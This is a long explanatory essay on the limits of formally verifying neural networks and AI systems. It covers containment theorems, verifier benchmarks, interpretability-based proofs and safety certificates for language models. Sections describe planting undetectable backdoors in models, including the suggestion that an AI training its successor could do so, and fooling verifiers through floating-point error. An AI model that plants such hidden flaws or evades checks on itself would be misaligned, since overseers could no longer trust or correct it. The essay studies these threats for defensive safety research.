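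In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) replaced the deleted backup with harm to humans. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They concluded that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. To apply their result about programs in general to a superintelligence, they assumed that it must be able to simulate any program.

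The following month, researchers at CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, accepted the theorem but rejected the conclusion in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Engineers need to know about particular programs, and they can choose ones that are easy to reason about. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The seL4 kernel is a more impressive example. Its developers finished a proof of its correctness 58 years after Rice proved his theorem.

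CSER also suggested that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. This is less realistic now that coding agents routinely write and run new programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. No algorithm can do both. But a cautious checker could run only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It would refuse some harmless programs, but it would never run a harmful one as long as its trusted base was sound. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but they did not consider that all the errors could be refusals of harmless programs.

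An operating system can prevent some harms without predicting them, for example by refusing a write to a locked folder. This works only if the system can detect the harm when it happens, which is harder for a persuasive lie in an email than for a forbidden write.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that formal verification covers only highly restricted classes of programs, and that such programs would be no use to a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Their proof does not support this judgement about usefulness. A system that designs vaccines could probably do much of its work with programs that always finish.

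### Finite networks and open-ended agents

Rice's theorem depends on programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. In a single pass through a neural network, however, the computer carries out a fixed list of simple operations and stops. On a real machine, the number of possible inputs is also finite. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) that takes 1,000 tokens at a time has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs. An algorithm could in principle try them all, so whether any of them produces a forbidden output is decidable, although no computer will ever finish the search.

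An agent calls a network repeatedly, stores notes and reads them back. If the notes and the running time can grow without limit, the agent may be able to simulate any program, in which case no algorithm can predict its behaviour on every input.

Limits on the agent make the question decidable again. If it must stop after k calls to the network, a verifier can treat the run as one calculation about k times as long. If it has m bits of memory and no time limit, it has at most 2ᵐ states, so without random choices or new messages it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. But even a kilobyte of memory allows 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. A proof also has to cover every reply that a user or a website might send, because messages from outside count as inputs.

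*Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo et al., 2025) proposes building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned and requiring every run to end. This avoids undecidability, but it leaves open how to specify "aligned" for the operations, and a run that is certain to end may still be far too long to check. For real machines, which all have finite memory, the practical obstacle is size.

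### Why one pass is already hard to check

Many networks are built from ReLU nodes. Such a node adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs

max(0, z)

so it passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A verifier wants to know whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that this question is NP-complete, even when simple linear inequalities define what is permitted and what is forbidden. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

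The argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, someone has to choose "true" or "false" for a set of variables so that every clause in a list comes out true, where each clause joins three terms with "or". An example with two clauses is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not a" as 1 − a. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

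y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three terms are 0, then y is 0; otherwise y is 1. The ReLU stops a clause with three true terms from counting three times. The network's output is the sum of all the y values. With n clauses, the output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. In the example, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1 give an output of 2, so the puzzle has a solution.

Now suppose the specification forbids an output of n. A verifier that could quickly find every violation in every network could also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

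The original proof had a mistake in it. A network's inputs need not be 0 or 1, so Katz and colleagues added a component meant to keep each input x very close to one or the other. It computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a tiny ε, and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = ½ gives 0, which meets the requirement. If every input is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1½, every clause counts as true, and the output reaches n even for puzzles with no solution. One remedy is to compute the distance between x and ½ instead, and to require that it equal exactly ½, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

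*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this gap and another, and the theorem still holds. Other mathematicians found the errors by reading the proof, much as De Millo and colleagues had described in 1979.

Their repair also shows where the difficulty comes from. Each ReLU node is either on, passing its input through, or off. Fixing which nodes are on makes the network linear, and a computer can then quickly check whether that pattern contains a violation. A verifier therefore only has to search the patterns, of which there are at most 2ⁿ for n nodes, rather than the infinitely many real-valued inputs. Katz and colleagues worked on prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, with 300 ReLU nodes each. Each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, the same number as in Sloman's check of 300 statements for consistency. For a network with a million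 nodes, the limit is a number with more than 300,000 digits.

Simplifying the network's shape doesn't make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that it remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with a single hidden layer and a single output. In a separate result, they proved that it is also NP-hard for networks whose weights take only three values. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit, but developers improve networks largely by making them bigger.

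The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case. If NP-complete problems have no fast method, every verifier will be slow on some networks, but those may be networks that encode difficult puzzles and that training would never produce. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks, because their search could ignore many of the nodes. Developers can also make verification easier by training networks so that few nodes switch on or off within the region that matters. The theorem does not show whether such shortcuts will be enough for larger networks. Someone who cites NP-completeness in favour of the displacement reading still needs experiments to show that trained networks are among the hard cases.

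A related result does limit what cleverer provers can achieve. One bad input is enough to prove a violation, and it is short and easy to check. A proof of safety must rule out every bad input, and no known general method always does this briefly. If, as most researchers believe, such short proofs do not always exist, then some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any system whose proofs a computer can check quickly. An AI that is superb at mathematics could find short proofs that people miss, but it could not find one for those networks, so developers who needed one would have to build a different network.

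Sälzer and Lange also pointed out that linear inequalities over pixels cannot express a property such as "the picture shows a bone with a hairline fracture". A fast verifier would not remove this limitation. A hospital that wants to prove that its network never misses such a fracture must first find another way to express the property formally.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the network's builder is honest. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network to judge loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets anyone with a secret key get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details. The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor, because applications altered in this way almost never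 occur by chance.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows two ways a dishonest trainer can hide a flaw in a model, both relying on unproved but standard assumptions in cryptography. The first works on any model if secure digital signatures exist, and nobody who can only query the model will find any input on which it differs from the original. The second hides the flaw even from someone who can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to two simple types of network built on random features. The trainer follows the prescribed method and tampers only with the random numbers. Finding the flaw would mean solving either problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or a statistics problem called sparse PCA, and nobody knows an efficient method for either.

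Undetectable tampering can make it impossible to certify robustness efficiently. Suppose that a training method produces networks in which no tiny change to an input alters the label. Suppose also that a dishonest trainer can produce networks that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest ones, but in which every input has a tiny change that alters its label. An efficient certifier that never approves a fragile network must reject all the tampered networks. It must also reject nearly all the honest ones, despite their robustness, because approving an appreciable share of them would distinguish them from the tampered ones.

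This is a stronger obstacle than NP-completeness because it applies to typical outputs of a training method rather than to rare hard cases. It is also narrower, because Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether flaws can be hidden from full inspection under other popular training methods. The theorem also does not show that accidental faults are undetectable, since nobody designed those around a secret key. The theorem matters most to people who use a network they did not train, though an AI system that helped to train its successor could be in the same position as the company in the example.

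In November 2026 Anthropic shared new results about lattice cryptography with outside cryptographers, some of whom published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The results include a quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure, though the attack is far beyond practical reach. The 2022 theorem relies on lattices without that structure, for which CIRG reported no improved attack and a stronger theoretical foundation. If anything, there is now more reason to believe that such flaws can stay hidden.

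The bank could also protect itself without having to detect a flaw, by asking for proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure using random numbers the bank supplied. Providing this proof takes the company much more work than training alone, and the proof doesn't help if the bank is also paying for expertise and doesn't know which procedure to specify.

Another defence removes flaws without looking for them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compared this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not any are present. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 58 modulo 100, pick a random number, say 40. Ask the program for 27 + 40, then for 58 − 40, and then for the sum of its two answers:

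67 + 18 = 85

An error planted at 27 + 58 has no effect, because the program never receives that input. Repeating the procedure with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a wrong result very unlikely.

The trick works because addition has a structure that links the answers to different questions. The theorems of 2024 make comparable assumptions about the correct labels, for instance that they lie close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. They assume nothing about the network, which its builder may have tampered with in any way. Nobody has shown that sound judgements about loans, let alone about harm, have such a structure. The procedure also guarantees only that tampering makes essentially no difference to the answer, which may still be wrong.

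How a flaw enters the network also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who control only the labels on training examples. If training can install a rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

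Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The theorem is encouraging about contaminated data, but the defender needs examples that trigger the flaw and may have none before the damage is done. The theorem does not cover attackers who control the random numbers or write directly to the weights.

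### The appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe systems, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. He argued that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, there is a formal proof of any safety property that a system actually has.

Kurt Gödel proved in his completeness theorem that a statement has a finite proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation where those axioms are true. A lift may be safe, but if the axioms do not include the fact that its door sensor works, they allow situations in which the motor runs with the door open. The lift's safety then cannot be proved until somebody adds the missing axiom.

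For programs with unlimited memory, no fixed list of true axioms can prove every true statement of the form "program p never deletes the backup." If one could, a computer could decide whether any program p ever deletes the backup by running p while searching through all possible proofs from those axioms. Eventually, either p would delete the backup or the search would find a proof that it never does. Rice's theorem rules out such a procedure. So some safe programs can't be proved safe from those axioms, and Omohundro's claim, taken literally, is false for them.

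Any true property of a fully described finite system can be proved, because a list of every case is a proof. For the lift with 32 combinations, this list fits on a page, but for an agent with a kilobyte of memory it would not fit in the universe. Some networks may have no proof much shorter than such a list.

An axiom can also be false. Omohundro and his collaborators give the example of a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A proof of this would normally assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these weaknesses had always been there. The newer post-quantum standards were not affected. A checker would have accepted a valid proof that relied on the weak cryptography,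 but an attacker who knew of the weakness could still have broken in.

Omohundro has a better argument that does not rely on Gödel. He wrote that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so people who want a safe one should design it around an explicit formal model. The seL4 engineers had reasons to believe each part of the kernel would work, and much of their proof consisted of writing those reasons out in full. Developers of a trained network usually have no such reasons to write out, only low error on the training examples and good test results.

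## Experiments in verifying neural networks

A verifier has only a neural network's weights to work from, because there are no designer's reasons to write out. It must calculate how high or low an output can go over a range of inputs. Since 2017 researchers have measured how much such calculations can prove, and some have tried to prove more by first working out what a network does.

### Bounds, straight lines and splits

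Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, that adds the outputs of two ReLU nodes:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1.5. The method that takes the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each node in turn. Each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method treats the two nodes as independent. In fact both depend on the same x, so one is always off when the other is on.

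Splitting the problem at x = 0 restores this information. If x is at least 0, the second node outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first node outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds.

The number of cases grows quickly as we split more units. Suppose a network adds up n copies of this unit, each with its own input, and we want to prove that the total never exceeds n. Each unit we have split contributes at most 1 to the bound, and every other unit contributes 2. The bound therefore comes down to n only after we have split all the units, which makes 2ⁿ cases, or more than a billion for 30 units. In this example, a verifier that examined each unit separately would need only 2n cases, but the later layers of a trained network mix the units together, so that shortcut is rarely available.

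A better way to save work is linear relaxation, which encloses each node between straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. If a ReLU node's input z can range from −1 to 1, its output never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. It also never falls below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and we get the true maximum without any split.

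Straight lines are not always enough. Consider

w = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − ½)

As x rises from −1 to 1, w stays at 0 until x = 0, climbs to ½, and falls back to 0. An upper bound on w needs a line above the first node and a line below the second:

w ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − ½)

The best slope, α = ¼, gives w ≤ ¾, so to prove that w never exceeds 0.6 we have to split at x = 0. Below 0, both nodes are off and w is 0. Above 0, the first node outputs exactly x, and α = ½ gives w ≤ ½.

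Branch and bound automates this procedure. The program computes a bound, stops if the bound is good enough to prove the property, and otherwise splits the problem and tries again on each part. It usually also searches for a counterexample. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, the method always reaches an answer for a ReLU network.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" when their enclosures are too loose, though they work well in practice. It also covers a theorem that for any network, there is another that behaves almost identically and can be verified with interval bounds. But the known construction is probably exponential in size, so it is not a practical replacement for a network that is hard to verify.

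### Collision avoidance, 2017 and 2026

In 2017 verifiers designed for neural networks could handle only one hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues tried to verify much larger networks, the 45 collision-avoidance networks mentioned above, which were prototypes for a system called ACAS Xu. Engineers wanted the networks because they took up less than 3 megabytes, while the lookup table they would replace took up more than 2 gigabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and its speed, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

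Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, looks for an input that violates the property. It repairs any node whose output doesn't match its input, and splits on a node only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest. In a preliminary trial on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved each one in at most 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver solved only three.

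The real properties were harder to prove. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold whenever the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs were slow, taking about 110 hours in total, but they needed only 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ patterns that a single network could have.

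A related property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice in such situations, held for only one of the 36 networks for which Katz and colleagues reported a result. The violations the verifier found turned out to be acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and may therefore prefer a turn even when the intruder is far away.

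The same questions are now easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which Reluplex did not use, and part from better bounds.

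### The yearly contest

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool can report that the property holds, produce a counterexample, or give up. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The α stands for adjustable slopes like those in the example, and the β for a way to build the splits into the bounds.

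In 2026 there were 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. That figure flatters the field, because nearly a third of the questions concerned very small sentence classifiers. Its results on six of the 24 sets of questions show more:

| Network | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
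| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, the largest network, has the best record apart from the two smallest networks. The choice of questions partly explains this. Some questions about VGG-16 allow a change to only one pixel, while the designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets removed questions that a simple method could answer. But transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are also harder to bound because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The transformers in the contest had only two or three layers, and their designers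 had simplified them to make verification feasible.

Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. In 2017, the larger version of the original transformer had about 213 million parameters, roughly 16,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. By this rough measure, the gap has not widened, contrary to the displacement reading. But parameter counts don't measure how much of a network's behaviour the proof covers, which is very little for VGG-16.

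The runner-up, Vibecheck, came close to winning. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions without a penalty. AI has therefore reduced the work of building a verifier, as well as the work of writing proofs about software. But Vibecheck still has to search, using the same kinds of bounds and splits as its rivals.

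### What the verifiers prove

Most of these questions about images concern robustness, the stop-sign property described above, which holds if the label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most ε. For the small transformers, ε is 1/255, one step of brightness on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Researchers summarise such results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has also proved robustness. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks specifically to make these proofs easier, and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images per network. Ladner and colleagues give the results for ordinary and wider versions of the same design:

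| Images and ε | Width | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ordinary | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ordinary | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

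In the top pair, the wider network is more accurate but has fewer proofs of robustness. It may be just as robust as the narrower one, since the verifier ran out of time on 14% of its images. The displacement reading would predict this. The other two pairs show hardly any such effect, so six networks can't establish a general rule.

Each certificate holds without exception for one image and its close neighbours, but certified accuracy is a statistic about a test set. Getting a proof about a new image requires running the verifier again.

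Robustness to small changes is also a strange requirement for language. Deleting the word "not" changes little of a sentence's text but can reverse its meaning, so a good system should often respond differently. Someone can also reword a harmful request completely without changing its meaning.

The sentence classifiers in the contest were an attempt to deal with this. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. The designers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. They then asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this task and a similar one about medical questions, α,β-CROWN found a violation in 61% of the boxes.

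Some of these violations may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, because a box also contains the points between the rewordings. The proofs, by contrast, are too narrow, because they cover a classifier with 4,000 parameters but not the much larger language model that produces its input or the chatbot that would have to give the honest answer.

Some of the contest's questions have a wider scope. One set, which includes a model of how the system moves, tests whether a safety condition for a simple control task holds over the entire range of states. The networks in this set have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. In 2026, the contest adopted a new specification format that can also relate several networks to each other. These changes expand what people can specify, but every quantity in such a specification still has to be a number that enters or leaves a network.

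### When the verdict is wrong

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. In single precision, a format that many networks use,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

because the format keeps only about seven digits. If the computer does the subtraction before adding the 1, the answer is 1. A ReLU node that receives this sum can therefore be on or off depending on the order of the additions.

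Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues instead measured the accumulated rounding error every few thousand steps and corrected it when it grew too large. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee a sound result.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. Jia and Rinard searched efficiently for inputs to an existing network that contradicted a verifier's claim of robustness. They also built networks whose design and weights caused another type of verifier to produce incorrect results.

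Verification is also difficult because a network's output can depend on the hardware that runs it. Two computers can add the same numbers in different orders, round differently, and so in effect run slightly different networks. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound check the wrong network, because they bound the full-precision model instead of the deployed one. A verifier can allow for every possible rounding, but this makes its bounds looser or its work slower. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

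For a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding errors are normally tiny compared with the changes a proof allows, so they matter mostly when an output is very close to the limit. They matter much more if the network comes from someone who wants it to pass, like the dishonest company in the loan example.

The contest's organisers met the problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they had accepted inputs that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another was credited with refuting it. In 2026 they required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly and ran the network in one fixed software environment. They conceded that in borderline cases the verdict is now reproducible but still depends on the software.

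Wrong answers have other causes too. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in 2026. α,β-CROWN received one and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94. The published count of penalties includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so it doesn't show how many false proofs there were. The organisers couldn't count those anyway, because they usually don't know the right answer and can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the small transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. The designers had already removed the cases in which a strong search found a counterexample, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed. ACT received penalties elsewhere, which is a reason for caution about this result.

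The scoring rule is also lax by the standards of safety. A tool earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so it gains on average from any answer that has less than a 1 in 16 chance of being wrong. SobolBox, another entrant, marks some properties as holding if it tests well-chosen inputs and finds no violation. Its author describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 115 such answers on ACAS Xu without a penalty.

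An independent checker can examine the Lean proofs described earlier. The contest doesn't yet require verifiers to produce checkable proofs, so anyone who relies on a verdict has to trust the whole verifier, including its fast GPU code. The organisers eventually want tools to produce a checkable proof whenever they report that a property holds. This seems more important now that an AI system can write a competitive verifier.

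### Proofs from understanding a network

Branch and bound does not use information about what a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights which procedure it follows. If the procedure is simple, a proof could use that fact to skip most of the cases.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a toy task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small single-layer transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so the researchers could try them all and compare the result with proofs that need less computation.

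The networks turned out to simply give each number in the sequence a weight, called attention, and then copy the number with the most weight. The weight grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, so in the sequence 5, 20, 7, 19, the 20 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 19.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. Each one produces a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the most damaging value that the missing part could have. Some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

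| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of how attention works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up two parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify two parts of the network, with a crude bound on the errors | 2²² | 0.0003% |

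The second strategy takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on a theorem that, for this type of network, being right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers implies being right on the full sequence. Even shorter proofs depend on more of the explanation of how the network works, and the accuracy they guarantee is much lower.

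These proofs lose so much because small errors add up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 terms, each no larger than e. If nothing is known about how they combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000e. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 100e. Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case error for one part of the network was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If they are right, this is a more serious obstacle than a lack of computing power, because the missing step in the proof would have no short justification.

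These guarantees are absolute, but they apply only to an average. A bound of 95.3% still allows the network to fail on nearly one sequence in twenty, and an attacker could choose those sequences. The method could bound other scores, including one for safety, if someone could define the score and the range of inputs precisely.

Later work has extended the approach, but not to large models. The transformers in the original 2024 experiments had no ReLU layers, which hold a large share of most language models' parameters. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof of how such a layer helps a small network add numbers as on a clock face, a step that earlier explanations had treated as a black box.

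People still had to write every proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck and outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the original network's internal activity as a combination of recognisable features. The construction works "in principle", but its error grows when several features act on the same node, as they often do in a trained network, so the problem of combining errors returns in another form.

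For now, compact proofs may be more useful as a test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this purpose because a wrong or vague explanation of a network leads to a weak bound or a long proof. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the network's performance an explanation accounts for, rather than relying on how plausible it sounds.

### Heuristic explanations

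The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has tried to get around the problem of errors by using heuristic explanations instead of proofs. Researchers first estimate how the network behaves by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. They then revise the estimate whenever someone finds a connection that matters.

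The two nodes at the start of this section can illustrate the idea. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, each node outputs ¼ on average. Assuming that they are unrelated, we would estimate the average of their product as

¼ × ¼ = 1/16

The true average is 0, because one of the nodes is always off. The estimate changes to 0 once somebody points this out, but nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake before then.

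The method might detect failures too rare for tests to find, because an estimate computed from the weights needs no trials. In May 2026, the center's researchers reported progress in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The paper shows, both in theory and by experiment, that their method estimates the average output of wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of layered nodes, much more efficiently than random sampling.

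The networks in these experiments were untrained and had random weights. This is the most favourable case for assuming that quantities are unrelated, because training creates the connections between them. In 2025, Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured more broadly that some method of this type can match or beat any estimate based on sampling. If the conjecture holds for trained networks, safety researchers would gain a powerful tool.

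However, the tool would not give them a guarantee, because an estimate for a particular trained network is neither an absolute bound nor a statistical one with a known margin of error. The estimate is only as good as the list of connections that people or programs have found, and that list could omit a hidden flaw, which is a connection somebody has deliberately concealed.

### Certificates for language models

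Standard verifiers don't fit language models well, and size is only one reason. They check whether a fixed input can lead to a forbidden output. A language model samples each token from the probabilities it calculates, adds it to the text, and runs again. For most prompts, some bad response has a probability above zero, so it is more useful to know how large that probability is.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a method related to linear relaxation to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The method tries to certify that the most probable next token stays the same under a small numerical perturbation. It checks the 20 leading candidates directly and uses a conservative bound for the other 50,000 or so. In one comparison on 50 samples, it gave no false certificates but was too conservative on 25. If its bounds are sound, the guarantee holds for every perturbation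 within a tiny neighbourhood, but it covers only one token, and an answer may run to hundreds.

*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's complete response to a given prompt will break a rule supplied by the user. The program explores possible responses and tracks their probabilities. If it has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.90 and forbidden ones with a total of 0.02, the remaining 0.08 is still unclassified, so the probability of a forbidden response lies between 0.02 and 0.10. Exploring more responses narrows this range.

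This guarantee is absolute because it doesn't rely on random sampling, but it covers only one prompt and one rule. It also works best for short answers. If a model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and no computer could explore enough such replies to narrow the range.

Other methods give weaker bounds that are easier to compute. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability of harmful outputs for a fixed prompt, using observed harmful and harmless outputs. A high bound can show that a model is dangerous, but the true probability may be much higher than the bound, so a low bound doesn't show that the model is safe.

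*C-SafeGen* (2026) puts an upper bound on the risk of harmful output and changes how the model chooses tokens to keep the risk within that bound. These changes depend on a guardrail, a second model trained to recognise harmful text. Because the guardrail is also a learned system, relying on the certificate means partly trusting the guardrail instead of the first model.

*Lumos* (2025) shows how loose such certificates can be. It tested two small language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on prompts combined with 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's safety training. For one prompt, the certificate put the smaller model's probability of a safe answer between 4% and 95%. For the larger model, the highest lower bound on any of the ten prompts was 79%, so even for that prompt the certificate did not rule out unsafe answers about one time in five.

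These bounds are statistical and depend on how the testers sample jailbreaks. More samples would tighten the bounds for jailbreaks from the same source, but not for jailbreaks from other sources.

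## Guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA programme

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, but one of its outputs, such as a dose for a drug pump, may be simple enough to check. Guaranteed safe AI relies on this difference. In its usual form, a network that nobody fully understands proposes an action, and a separate program allows the action only if it can show that the action is safe.

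### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its 17 authors knew how hard networks are to verify. They included Clark Barrett, who had helped build Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, who had found the tiny changes that make a vision network mislabel a school bus.

Under their definition, the world model must cover every future effect of the system that bears on safety. The specification must reflect the risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier may produce a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes reliable as the computer runs longer.

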